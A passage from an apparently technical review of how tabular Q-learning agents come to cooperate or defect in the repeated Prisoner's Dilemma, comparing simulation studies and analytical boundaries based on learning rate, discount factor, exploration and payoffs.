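Raising alpha sped up learning throughout the range but sometimes lowered the final share of cooperative pairs. With alpha and epsilon at 0.1 or 0.2, batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds quickly produced high cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn conclude that an algorithm that eventually cooperates may be of little use, or pose little threat as a tool for collusion, if it needs an unrealistic number of rounds.

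### The learning rate and the discount factor together

Barfuss and Meylahn held gamma near 1 in all their simulations. Ding and colleagues (2023) varied both gamma and alpha for two Q-learners that played with T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2 and explored at epsilon = 0.01. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* reproduces their map of the results, which has three regions.

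| Region | Learning rate | Discount factor | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Low | High | High cooperation |
| II | Too high for the discount factor | Varies | Full defection |
| III | Low | Low | Low to moderate cooperation |

In region I, the players sustained cooperation by playing win-stay, lose-shift. They earned nearly equal payoffs over most of the map, but near the edges of region I one player could earn noticeably more than the other.

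The payoffs make cooperation easy to support, because win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium whenever gamma is above about 0.2, but a high alpha can still destroy cooperation. At gamma = 0.9, the value of cooperating after CC is about 0.68 higher than the value of defecting. If the partner defects at random, the learner's target for cooperating drops by about 2.1, and its estimate of that value falls by alpha times that amount. A single stray defection is therefore enough to make the learner prefer defecting if alpha is above about one third, while at alpha = 0.1 it would take several in quick succession.

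Region III is harder to explain. With these payoffs, always-defect is the only equilibrium when gamma is below about one sixth, so any cooperation there cannot be an equilibrium. It may still have been slowly declining when the runs stopped, as Goll and colleagues saw in learners without memory.

Simulations with many players show a similar pattern. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024), players decide whether to contribute to a common pool that benefits everyone in their group, and cooperation again emerges when alpha is small and gamma is large. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) adds reputations. With gamma at 0.9, raising alpha took the population from high cooperation to full defection, and with alpha at 0.1, raising gamma increased cooperation. Results from many players support the general pattern but cannot confirm the alpha and gamma values at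 which two learners would switch between cooperation and defection.

*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) tries to predict the boundary from the payoffs. It uses replicator dynamics from evolutionary biology, where a strategy spreads in proportion to how much better it does than average. It calculates the ratio between the strengths of the pulls towards the two opposite outcomes from the payoffs under grim trigger. The predicted boundary lies where this ratio equals gamma/(1 − gamma) multiplied by a correction for exploration. Gamma/(1 − gamma) is the combined weight of all future rounds relative to the present one. It equals 1 at gamma = 0.5 and 9 at gamma = 0.9.

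By contrast, Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou (2011), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found that a high learning rate and a low discount factor, with a suitable exploration schedule, increased cooperation between learners that used tables. With their payoffs of 5, 4, −2 and −3, win-stay, lose-shift only needs a discount factor above 0.17, so a fairly low one need not rule it out. Their exploration schedule may explain why a high learning rate helped. The softmax temperature started at 11 and was within 0.1 of its floor of 1 after 500 rounds, by which time a learner with a low learning rate would barely have changed its estimates. A high learning rate may therefore help when learners have only a few hundred rounds to explore widely, even if it makes cooperation more fragile over a million rounds.

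### Why the early learners cooperated so little

Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that Sandholm and Crites used too few rounds and too little exploration in each trial to see a high rate of cooperation. The finding that longer exploration schedules helped is consistent with the point about exploration. The number of rounds is a less convincing explanation, at least for the experiment that ran for 62.5 million rounds, about sixty times as many as Barfuss and Meylahn's online learners needed. However, a falling temperature can end useful exploration long before the last round.

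The payoffs are another possible explanation. Usui and Ueda derived the condition gamma > (T − R)/(R − P) for win-stay, lose-shift, which gives the following thresholds for the payoffs in each experiment.

| Experiment | T, R, P, S | Gamma must exceed | Mutual cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandholm and Crites | 5, 3, 1, 0 (scaled down) | 1 | Half of the final rounds |
| Vassiliades and Christodoulou, usual payoffs | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 12% |
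| Foerster and colleagues, baseline | 0, −1, −2, −3 | 1 | Little |
| Vassiliades and Christodoulou, evolved payoffs | 6.37, 3.01, −41.04, −44.05 | 0.08 | Almost 100% |
| Barfuss and Meylahn, online | 1.5, 1, 0, −0.2 | 0.5 | Almost 100% |

In the first three rows, win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium at any discount factor below 1, so memory-one learners could not have settled on it however long they played. The payoffs may therefore have caused the low cooperation, but this is an inference from the equilibrium condition, and the experiments differ in many other ways.

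It does fit two details of the results. Sandholm and Crites found that learners with longer histories did better, and on their payoffs a second round of memory allows the forgiving All-or-None equilibrium. The partial cooperation they observed could also come from grim trigger, which these payoffs allow. Once exploration has faded, a pair that happens to be cooperating under grim trigger no longer makes the exploratory slips that would end its cooperation. Vassiliades and Christodoulou kept epsilon fixed at 0.1, so their learners continued to make such slips.

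Vassiliades and Christodoulou came closest to a direct test by changing the payoffs while keeping the learning algorithm the same. They used an evolutionary search that kept the game a Prisoner's Dilemma and retained the payoffs that produced the most mutual cooperation. In the resulting game, each player gets 44.05 less from mutual defection than from mutual cooperation, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets only 3.36 more than by cooperating. Softmax learners that had barely cooperated with the usual payoffs cooperated almost all the time within 1,000 rounds of this game.

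The test has a flaw, because larger payoffs also make softmax learners less random. Starting values near zero would also be far too high for a game where mutual defection gives −41.04, and such optimism can push learners out of defection. Another experiment helps to separate the scale of the payoffs from their proportions. When they confined all four payoffs to between −1 and 1, the best game the search found still gave about 52 percent mutual cooperation, compared with 12 percent for 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its payoffs span at most 2 points instead of 5, which should have made the learners more random. Widening the range to between −32 and 32 raised mutual cooperation to about 95 percent, so scale probably mattered too.

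A cleaner test would rerun Sandholm and Crites's learners with R raised from 3 to 3.5 before scaling. This change restores the win-stay, lose-shift equilibrium without changing the range of payoffs. If the payoffs were the obstacle, memory-one learners with a gamma well above the new threshold of 0.6 should then cooperate much more often on the same exploration schedule.

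## Long simulations: the share of time spent cooperating when exploration never stops

Most early experimenters let exploration fade out so that each run could end with a fixed pair of strategies. A program that has to cope with changing conditions must keep exploring, because otherwise it will never find out that an action it rejected has become the better one. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) gives adaptability as one reason to keep exploring throughout learning.

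If alpha and epsilon both stay constant, two learners never settle permanently on a pair of strategies. Random moves keep disturbing their estimates, and eventually a run of unlucky rounds reverses the order of two Q-values and changes a strategy. The share of time the learners spend in each pair of strategies therefore matters more than the pair they hold when the run stops. Suppose they alternate between both playing win-stay, lose-shift, for ten million rounds at a time on average, and both playing always-defect, for two million. They then spend five-sixths of their time in the cooperative pair.

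In July 2026, Meylahn and Schäfer studied two Q-learners that never stop exploring, with separate tables and one round of memory. They wanted to predict when the learners would spend more than half of their time playing cooperative strategies, which they call dominance.

### Which strategy pairs keep coming back

Their theorem concerns pairs of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best reply to some strategy, though not necessarily to the partner's. For any payoffs, gamma and epsilon, there is a critical alpha below which play returns to every such pair infinitely often. These pairs always include the one in which both players use always-defect, and they include the one in which both use win-stay, lose-shift whenever that is an equilibrium. Neither cooperation nor defection is therefore permanent below the critical alpha.

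The proof relies on exploration. In any stretch of K rounds, the players' random moves could by chance match any two strategies, and each player would then seem to face an opponent with a fixed strategy. A known error bound for Q-learning with constant alpha shows that, if K is large and alpha is small, the player has a positive probability of learning the best reply to that opponent. This can happen from any starting point, so over an endless run it happens again and again.

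The theorem doesn't give a useful estimate of the wait. A given pair of moves has a probability of at least epsilon²/4 in each round. (The paper has epsilon², a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) At epsilon = 0.1, the guaranteed minimum probability of a particular sequence of 1,000 rounds is therefore 0.0025 to the power of 1,000. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the formula for the critical alpha gives less than 0.0004 at gamma = 0.55 and less than 0.00002 at gamma = 0.85. Meylahn and Schäfer's main simulations use an alpha of at least 0.1, so the theorem as proved doesn't cover them, although the true critical value may be much higher.

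The process can also return to a pair infinitely often without the shares of time ever stabilising. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture, but have not proved, that for small alpha the shares converge to a single long-run distribution whatever the starting values. Their suggested approach to a proof requires the randomness in the process to smooth out small differences between starting tables, and they say it is unclear whether it does. Such smoothing looks unlikely, because a round has only four possible outcomes and so can move a given pair of tables to only four new positions. They note that random noise in the payoffs would probably remove the difficulty, and that the conjecture could be true even if this approach fails.

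### The smallest gap

Learners stay in an equilibrium longer when their Q-value estimates fluctuate less and when it takes a larger fluctuation to change a strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer base their prediction on the second factor alone. A strategy changes when the two Q-values in some state swap order, which is most likely in the state where they are closest. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure an equilibrium's stability by the smallest gap between the two Q-values across all states.

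Without exploration, the gaps follow from the equations for the two equilibria:

- Under win-stay, lose-shift, after CC or DD, cooperating leads by gamma × (R − P) − (T − R).
- Under win-stay, lose-shift, after CD or DC, defecting leads by gamma × (R − P) + (P − S), which is always larger.
- Under always-defect, defecting leads by P − S in every state.

The smallest gaps are equal when gamma × (R − P) − (T − R) = P − S, or

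gamma = (T − R + P − S) / (R − P).

Above this value of gamma, win-stay, lose-shift has the larger minimum gap, and Meylahn and Schäfer predict that cooperation dominates. With T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, the boundary is 0.7, but the cooperative equilibrium exists for any gamma above 0.5. At gamma = 0.6, cooperating after CC is worth only 0.1 more than defecting under win-stay, lose-shift, while defecting is worth 0.2 more than cooperating under always-defect. Learners can therefore reach cooperation but should leave it more easily than they leave defection. At gamma = 0.9, the gap under win-stay, lose-shift is 0.4.

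Exploration shrinks the cooperative gap, as the equilibrium calculations showed. Including it changes only the denominator:

gamma = (T − R + P − S) / { (1 − epsilon) × [ (1 − epsilon/2) × (R − P) − (epsilon/2) × (T − S) ] }

At epsilon = 0.1, the boundary for the same payoffs rises to about 0.90. It passes 1 when epsilon is about 0.14, and above that always-defect has the larger gap at every discount factor. Win-stay, lose-shift remains an equilibrium for patient Q-learners until epsilon reaches about 0.27, so cooperation is possible but fragile over a wide range of exploration rates.

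The same comparison may explain why none of Bertrand and colleagues' runs with a shared table ended in cooperation at epsilon = 0.4, although win-stay, lose-shift was still an equilibrium. With their payoffs and gamma, the cooperative gap at this epsilon is 0.12 and the gap under always-defect is 0.20. The two gaps are equal at an epsilon of one third. But their runs lasted only 2,000 rounds, so they don't measure the long-run share of time spent cooperating.

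### The role of the sucker's payoff

When exploration is negligible, S does not affect whether win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium, but it does affect how stable always-defect is. A learner that tries cooperating with a defector usually receives S instead of P. If S is only slightly below P, the learner's value estimate for defecting is only slightly higher than its estimate for cooperating, and a few lucky rounds can reverse the order. This reversal is much less likely when S is far below P.

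The boundary without exploration can also be written as (T − S)/(R − P) − 1. Lowering S therefore harms cooperation as much as raising T by the same amount. Cooperation can dominate at some discount factor only if the gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, is more than half of the full range of payoffs, T − S.

| T, R, P, S | Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium | Win-stay, lose-shift has the larger gap |
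| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5, 1, 0, −0.2 | gamma above 0.50 | gamma above 0.70 |
| 1.5, 1, 0, −0.5 | gamma above 0.50 | never |
| 1.25, 1, 0, −0.25 | gamma above 0.25 | gamma above 0.50 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | never | never |
| 5, 3.5, 1, 0 | gamma above 0.60 | never |
| 5, 4, 1, 0 | gamma above 0.33 | gamma above 0.67 |

In the donation game, where cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, the boundary is 2c/(b − c), twice the threshold for existence.

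The fifth row is relevant to the idea of rerunning the early experiments with R raised to 3.5. At that value, the gaps would still favour always-defect at every discount factor below 1, so setting R to 4 would be a better test of learners that keep exploring.

### What the gap leaves out

Meylahn and Schäfer ignore the size of the fluctuations because epsilon is the same in every equilibrium, though they acknowledge that the fluctuations also depend on the payoffs. Geng and colleagues worked out the effect of noise in a simpler case, a one-shot game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Their learner plays against a copy of itself and updates from large batches. The expected time it spends in an equilibrium grows exponentially with the square of the gap divided by the variance of the noise, so it can stay in an equilibrium with a small gap for a long time if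 there is little noise there.

Nobody has derived the equivalent formula for two separate learners with memory, but a rough calculation suggests that leaving out the noise from the partner's random moves does little harm in one example. The example uses the same payoffs as before, 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.2, with gamma at 0.9 and epsilon at 0.1. In a win-stay, lose-shift pair, a random move by the partner shifts the target for cooperating after CC by about 2.0 and the target for defecting by about 0.7. In an always-defect pair, the shifts are 1.2 and 1.5. For learners that update after every round, the variance of the gap grows with the sum of the squared shifts, which is similar for the two pairs, at 4.4 for the first and 3.7 for the second.

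With large batches, by contrast, most of the noise comes from the action that learners rarely try. The shift for that action is smaller under win-stay, lose-shift than under always-defect, which favours cooperation. This may be why the batch learners of Barfuss and Meylahn often cooperated at epsilon = 0.2, even though always-defect had the larger gap there. Dividing each gap by the shift for the rarely tried action gives about 0.23 for win-stay, lose-shift and 0.19 for always-defect, so win-stay, lose-shift then has the larger value. These figures don't account for how often the learners visit each state.

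The boundary also counts the first reversal as an escape, however little it changes the rate of cooperation. If two always-defect players start to prefer cooperation after CC, they are playing grim trigger and will still defect nearly all the time. But two win-stay, lose-shift players lose most of their cooperation as soon as they stop cooperating after CC.

Martucci and colleagues provide some independent support for using the gaps. Their learners play long batches, keep exploring, and move their acting Q-values only part of the way towards the new estimates after each batch. For a two-state version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they proved that the gaps bound the basins of attraction of grim trigger and always-defect in the noise-free limit. Smaller steps enlarge the basin of whichever equilibrium the gaps favour, so gradual updating doesn't by itself favour cooperation.

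### Testing the boundary

Meylahn and Schäfer tested their prediction with T fixed at 1 and S at 0, values that any Prisoner's Dilemma can be rescaled to match. They varied P from 0.025 to 0.5 and R from 0.525 to 0.975. Alpha and epsilon each took the values 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and gamma took the values 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. They ran each of the 13,680 combinations for 200 million rounds from each of ten sets of starting Q-values: one optimistic, one pessimistic, three taken from the three equilibria, and five random.

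For each combination, the boundary predicts whether cooperation or defection dominates. Meylahn and Schäfer scored these predictions with the macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for cooperation and for defection. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For cooperation, precision is the share of combinations predicted to be cooperative that are cooperative, and recall is the share of cooperative combinations that were predicted to be cooperative.

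For example, suppose cooperation dominates in 30 of 100 cases, and a rule labels 30 cases as cooperative, 25 of them correctly. Precision and recall for cooperation are both 25/30, or 0.83. For defection, they are both 65/70, or 0.93. The macro F1 score is 0.88. A rule that gives every case the same label scores at most 0.5, however common that label is.

The score depends on what counts as cooperation:

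| Cooperation dominates if | Macro F1 score |
| --- | --- |
| Cooperative strategy pairs take up more than half of the time | 0.91–0.92 |
| Mutual defection fills less than half of the rounds | about 0.95 |
| Mutual cooperation fills at least half of the rounds | 0.6–0.7 |
| Mutual cooperation exceeds half the rate under win-stay, lose-shift | 0.7–0.9 |

The first row counts only the time spent in five strategy pairs, each with both players using the same strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer classed win-stay, lose-shift, always-cooperate and lose-shift as cooperative, and always-defect and grim trigger as uncooperative. Averaged over the payoffs and discount factors, players spent 77 to 90 percent of the time in these five pairs, depending on alpha and epsilon. Grim trigger was almost absent. Always-cooperate and lose-shift appeared mainly when R was close to T, which left little to gain from exploiting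 a cooperator.

Shifting the boundary along R, P or gamma lowered the score, which is good evidence that the formula puts it in roughly the right place. The formula has no constants fitted to the simulations. However, its boundary is a straight line when plotted against R and P, while the simulated learners switched from defection to cooperation along a curve that bent more at higher gamma.

### Less defection without full cooperation

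The score falls to 0.6–0.7 in the third row largely because the learners spend much of their time in CD and DC. These outcomes are most common near the boundary and on the side where cooperation is predicted. A pair can therefore escape mutual defection without reaching mutual cooperation in most rounds.

Some of these mismatches come from exploration. At epsilon = 0.2, two players that follow win-stay, lose-shift make different moves in 18 percent of rounds and both cooperate in only about 67 percent. If a pair divided its time between win-stay, lose-shift and always-defect at this exploration rate, it would need to spend about three quarters of its time in win-stay, lose-shift for both players to cooperate in half of all rounds. At epsilon = 0.1, it would need to spend about 61 percent.

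The fourth row corrects for this by lowering the threshold to half of what win-stay, lose-shift would achieve at the same epsilon. The score improves but remains below the one for mutual defection, because the players also spend some of the time in strategy pairs where they behave differently from each other. Meylahn and Schäfer conclude that the boundary marks where defection stops dominating and is a poorer guide to where full mutual cooperation begins.

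### How long is long enough

Long-run shares mean little if the run is so short that they still depend on where the learners started. Before the main test, Meylahn and Schäfer checked which settings avoided this problem by running the same ten starts with alpha and epsilon between 0.01 and 0.2 and gamma between 0.65 and 0.85. They accepted a setting if the share of time spent in each of the five pairs differed by less than five percentage points between any two starts.

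Runs with low alpha and epsilon failed the test even after 200 million rounds. The exploration rate needed to pass was roughly proportional to gamma/alpha, so halving alpha would require about twice as much exploration. At gamma = 0.85, many runs switched between strategy pairs so rarely that their shares of time were unreliable. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore kept alpha and epsilon at 0.1 or above and gamma at 0.85 or below, though a few high-gamma settings were still borderline.

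When alpha and epsilon were both lowered to 0.05, the score for strategy pairs fell to 0.85 and recall for the harder of the two labels fell to 0.67. With both at 0.025, the score fell to 0.82 and recall to 0.64. It is unclear whether the formula is less accurate at these rates or whether 200 million rounds are too few.

These limits exclude some of the most interesting cases. With payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.2 and epsilon at 0.1, the boundary is 0.90, above every discount factor in the test, so the test could check only the prediction that defection dominates. The thousand online pairs that Barfuss and Meylahn ran had a discount factor of 0.98 and epsilon at 0.01, where the boundary is about 0.72. These pairs cooperated almost all the time, as predicted, but a single favourable setting is weak evidence. With epsilon so low, it is also unclear how long the runs would need to be before the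 starting values stopped affecting the result.

How long a simulation's rounds would take in practice depends on how often the learners act. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that one million steps would take dozens of years if prices changed every hour. At that pace, 200 million rounds would take almost 23,000 years. A program that made a thousand decisions per second would finish them in a little over two days.

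### An earlier frontier fitted to simulations

Maximilian Schaefer's *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* had already examined the lower rates in a large simulation study. Schaefer varied alpha and epsilon from 0.01 to 0.1 and ran each of 150,000 combinations of settings 100 times, for one million rounds per run. He read the strategies from the final Q-tables instead of measuring the share of time spent cooperating.

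He counted a pair of strategies as cooperative if players following it without exploring did not stay in mutual defection forever and neither received the sucker's payoff more than half of the time in the long run. Grim trigger fails because its players never leave mutual defection. Most of the pairs that passed used win-stay, lose-shift, always-cooperate or lose-shift. Two players that took turns exploiting each other could also pass, since each would receive the sucker's payoff exactly half of the time.

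To predict where such pairs emerge, Schaefer applied replicator dynamics to a large population in which some members play grim trigger and the rest always defect. If there are too few cooperators, they mostly meet defectors and die out, but above a tipping point they take over. The model can be pictured as a hill with its peak at the tipping point and a valley on each side, one for full cooperation and one for full defection. The "energy" of each outcome is the drop from the peak to its valley. Cooperation emerges when its drop is large enough relative to the drop for defection:

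energy for cooperation / energy for defection = gamma/(1 − gamma) × epsilon × K

Schaefer estimated K from the simulations, separately for each alpha. A lower sucker's payoff, S, moves the tipping point towards full cooperation and makes the drop to defection larger, so this frontier, like the dominance boundary, depends on S.

The two formulas can give noticeably different answers. With T = 1, R = 0.9, P = 0, gamma = 0.75, and alpha and epsilon both 0.1, Schaefer's frontier predicts cooperation if S is above about −0.29, and the dominance boundary predicts it if S is above about −0.43. This difference is within the typical error of Schaefer's fit. The formulas also define cooperation differently, since Schaefer's frontier predicts where cooperative strategies become common after one million rounds, while the dominance boundary predicts where they take up more than half of the time in the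 long run.

They disagree more fundamentally about the learning rate, alpha. It doesn't appear in Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary, and their score hardly changed between alpha = 0.1 and 0.2. Schaefer's K rises from about 31 at alpha = 0.01 to about 1,400 at alpha = 0.1, which makes the condition for cooperation much stricter. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, also found that cooperation needs a low alpha as well as a high gamma. They observed that players became tolerant of their partner's defections before cooperation collapsed. They also found that more exploration could help or hurt cooperation, whereas in Meylahn and Schäfer's formula it always raises the discount factor that cooperation needs.

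The length of the runs may explain part of the disagreement over alpha. When Schaefer replaced optimistic starting values with pessimistic ones, his learners cooperated less throughout, so one million rounds had not erased the effect of the starting values. The frontier still marked where cooperation began to emerge. He got similar results from runs of five million rounds, but Meylahn and Schäfer found that even 200 million can be too few when alpha and epsilon are low.

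Schaefer states that his frontier has no theoretical derivation. The population model has no Q-values and no memory of the previous round, except that its payoffs assume grim trigger, which his definition of cooperation excludes. The frontier was sharp only where gamma and R were high enough to make grim trigger easy to sustain. Closer to grim trigger's threshold, cooperation increased gradually, and at low alpha some settings produced high cooperation where the formula predicted defection.

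## Learners without memory: cooperation without reciprocity

Removing a learner's memory of the last round tests whether cooperation requires reciprocity. With only one Q-value per action, the learner cannot reward or punish earlier moves, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium at any discount factor. If two such learners still cooperate, a reciprocal strategy cannot be the cause.

Learners without memory cooperate in some games. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, ran pairs of memoryless Q-learners on the payoffs that Bertrand and colleagues also used: T = 2 + g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g. Each player has two dollars and can keep them (defect) or put them into a pool (cooperate). The pool is multiplied by g, which is between 1 and 2, and the players share it equally. Defecting earns 2 − g more than cooperating, whatever the other player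 does, but mutual cooperation earns each player 2(g − 1) more than mutual defection. A higher g therefore reduces the gain from defecting and increases the gain from mutual cooperation.

Each run lasted 100,000 rounds, with epsilon at 0.1, alpha at 0.05, gamma at 0.9 and initial values higher than any the game can produce. The paper reports 100 runs in the text but 1,000 per value of g in a caption. The pairs learned to defect only when g was low. When g was high, both players preferred cooperation most of the time, with short bouts of defection at irregular intervals.

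### How the cycle works

A learner updates only the value of the action it has just played, so it updates the value of its greedy action far more often than the value of the other action. The example below uses the same settings with g = 1.8, so the payoffs are 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8. Both players start with a slight preference for cooperation, and the second player defects by chance in round 1.

| After round | Moves | First player: C | First player: D | Second player: C | Second player: D |
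| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | 35.10 | 35.05 | 35.10 | 35.05 |
| 1 | C, D | 35.01 | 35.05 | 35.10 | 35.07 |
| 2 | D, C | 35.01 | 35.06 | 35.01 | 35.07 |
| 3 | D, D | 35.01 | 34.99 | 35.01 | 34.99 |
| 4 | C, C | 35.02 | 34.99 | 35.02 | 34.99 |

In round 1 the first player receives 1.8, and its value for cooperating falls below its value for defecting. It therefore defects in round 2, which makes the second player's value for cooperating fall below its value for defecting. In round 3 both players defect and each receives 2, so each player's value for defecting falls.

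The values for cooperating don't change in round 3, because neither player cooperates. They are still close to 35, which the players learned mostly from partners that cooperated. Both players therefore cooperate again in the same round and receive 3.6, which supports the outdated estimate. If only one had cooperated, it would have received 1.8 and lowered its estimate. After that, a player occasionally explores by defecting against a cooperator and earns 3.8, which slowly raises the value of defecting until the cycle starts again.

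The players explore independently, but each one's payoff depends on both moves, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

### The point where both actions have equal value

To find out where the cycles lead, Banchio and Mantegazza replaced the random updates with a continuous average, as if the updates were tiny and very frequent. The value of defecting rises relative to the value of cooperating while both players prefer cooperation, and falls relative to it while both prefer defection. Near the cooperative resting point, these changes therefore push the two values toward each other, and the values settle where the changes balance.

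With g = 1.8 and the settings above, the values of cooperating and defecting both settle at 35.09, compared with 36 for permanent mutual cooperation and 20 for permanent mutual defection. At this point, it takes about 134 rounds in which both players prefer cooperation to raise the value of defecting by as much as one round in which both prefer defection lowers it. The players therefore prefer cooperation about 99 percent of the time, even though the two actions have equal value. In the simulations, the values cycle around this point instead of staying at it.

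The cooperative resting point exists only if

epsilon < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

| g | Epsilon must be below | Time spent preferring cooperation at epsilon = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.67 | 99% |

The formal proposition requires exploration to be low, but one sentence in the paper's discussion reverses the condition and requires it to be large enough. Even when exploration is below the limit, some starting values lead to permanent defection. Gamma appears in neither the limit nor the percentages.

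The result assumes that both players start with identical values. In the averaged model, the values then stay identical, much as if the players shared one table. Without this assumption, the averaged model behaves chaotically, but Banchio and Mantegazza report that it stays around a similar point and that the predicted share of cooperation fits their simulations well.

### Updating both actions at the same pace

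If outdated estimates cause the cooperation, it should end when learners keep their estimates for both actions current. A learner can do this by updating both estimates after every round, if it can calculate what the action it didn't take would have earned against the opponent's move.

In this game, defecting always earns 2 − g more than cooperating, and the two targets contain the same estimate of future rewards. Each update therefore moves the difference between the two values a fraction alpha of the way towards a lead of 2 − g for defecting. With g = 1.8 and alpha = 0.05, a learner whose value for cooperating starts one point ahead will prefer defection after 35 rounds, whatever the opponent does.

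Banchio and Mantegazza prove that, in their averaged model of any game with a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do), a learner that updates all its actions at the same speed learns that strategy. Low exploration matters because it makes the speeds unequal, and other causes of unequal speeds can also produce coupling.

### When exploration fades away

Waltman and Kaymak had already shown that the long-run result depends on the form of exploration. They proved their results for learners with no memory, an alpha of 1 and exploration close to zero. They also set gamma to 0, since a learner with a single state cannot affect which state comes next. Each action's Q-value is then the last payoff from that action.

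Under these assumptions, a single defection destroys mutual cooperation. The victim's value for cooperating drops straight to S, so the victim starts defecting. The first defector now receives P for defecting but still values cooperating at R, so it cooperates again and receives S. Both players then defect. Cooperation can return only if both cooperate by chance in the same round.

For epsilon-greedy learners, the first event has a probability of about epsilon per round and the second a probability of epsilon²/4. At epsilon = 0.01, the first happens once in about 100 rounds and the second once in 40,000. As epsilon approaches zero, so does the share of time spent cooperating, whatever the payoffs.

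Under softmax exploration, moves that look worse are also rarer. A player that leaves mutual cooperation gives up an apparent advantage of R − P. To leave mutual defection, two players must each give up an apparent advantage of P − S at the same time. As the temperature approaches zero, the learners therefore cooperate if

R − P > 2(P − S)

and defect if the inequality is reversed. This is cooperation outside any equilibrium, since each player would earn more by defecting against the other's fixed action.

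Waltman and Kaymak then tested lower learning rates in runs of 500,000 rounds, with exploration that started high and gradually decreased. The table shows how many of 50 pairs cooperated in the last round.

| Exploration | T, R, P, S | alpha = 0.05 | alpha = 0.2 | alpha = 0.5 | alpha = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 10, 9, 1, 0 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Softmax | 10, 9, 2, 0 | 1 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
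| Softmax | 10, 6, 2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 10, 9, 1, 0 | 48 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 10, 9, 2, 0 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

No epsilon-greedy pair cooperated with payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0, and no pair of either kind cooperated with payoffs of 10, 6, 3 and 0. The softmax results at alpha = 1 fit the theory well. In the third row, where the two sides of the condition are equal, the theory predicts cooperation a third of the time, and 10 of the 50 pairs cooperated in the test.

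Waltman and Kaymak's theorem predicts that epsilon-greedy learners with a low alpha will always defect, yet 48 of 50 pairs cooperated with the most favourable payoffs. This makes it hard to accept, for such learners, their description of their predictions as quite robust. The mechanism Banchio and Mantegazza describe explains why alpha matters so much. At alpha = 1, a single bad payoff erases the high estimate for cooperating, while at alpha = 0.05 it lowers the estimate only a twentieth as much.

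Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, extended the theory to any learning rate alpha. He studied the limit in which players explore enough and then stop, and derived a closed-form condition on alpha and the payoffs that determines whether they learn to cooperate or defect. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, players in this limit learn only mutual defection, as Waltman and Kaymak found for alpha = 1. Under softmax, they can learn to cooperate for some values of alpha and the payoffs. The analysis also covers two learners with different exploration rules. Moriyama, Kurihara and Numao, in *Cooperation-Eliciting Prisoner's Dilemma Payoffs for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derived another payoff condition that helps memoryless Q-learners cooperate.

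### Why defection wins eventually, and why it takes so long

For epsilon-greedy learners, theory predicts defection as exploration vanishes, but simulations often show cooperation. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, reconcile the two by distinguishing the long-run outcome from the time learners take to reach it. They prove that the long-run share of time spent in mutual defection approaches one as exploration becomes rarer. The proof holds for any positive learning rate and discount factor, and covers price competition and auctions as well as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

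The cause is again that learners can leave mutual cooperation more easily than mutual defection. Single exploratory moves, even with long gaps between them, can gradually undo cooperation. But once both players value cooperating at less than permanent mutual defection, a player who cooperates alone earns only S, and both continue to defect. Cooperation can return only if both players explore at the same time, which becomes vanishingly rare compared with single exploratory moves.

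Coupling delays this outcome as long as the players change their preferences at nearly the same time. But their random moves differ, so one may eventually switch to defection well before the other. The other then keeps cooperating with a defector, and its value for cooperating falls. The averaged model with identical starting values leaves out this possibility.

Xu and Zhao tested the averaged model's predictions on the same payoffs and found three discrepancies:

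- The model predicts more cooperation at lower exploration rates. In simulations with gamma at 0.99 and alpha at 0.05, lowering epsilon from 0.1 to 0.00001 reduced cooperation for g up to 1.6.
- The model predicts that gamma has no effect. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially reduced cooperation for g up to 1.6.
- The model should become more accurate as alpha shrinks. At epsilon = 0.00001, lowering alpha from 0.05 to 0.005 instead raised the g needed for cooperation from about 1.6 to about 1.8.

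The runs were longer when alpha or epsilon was lower. Those with epsilon at 0.1 lasted 100,000 rounds, as in the original experiment, and the longest lasted ten billion. Given enough time, learners with an alpha of 0.005 ended up defecting even at g = 1.87, where the payoff for defecting is only slightly higher.

The effect of gamma is surprising, because a memoryless learner has no future punishment to fear. Xu and Zhao explain it by splitting the Q-learning update into two parts:

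change in Q(a) = alpha × (1 − gamma) × [r/(1 − gamma) − Q(a)] + alpha × gamma × [max Q − Q(a)]

The first part of the update moves an action's estimated value towards the value of receiving the current payoff forever. The second moves it towards the learner's highest current estimate, whatever the payoff was. At gamma = 0.99, the second part has 99 times the weight of the first. Exploring a poor action can therefore raise its estimated value because the estimate for the other action is high. This slows the discovery that defection has the higher payoff, so a high discount factor prolongs cooperation without giving either player a reason to cooperate.

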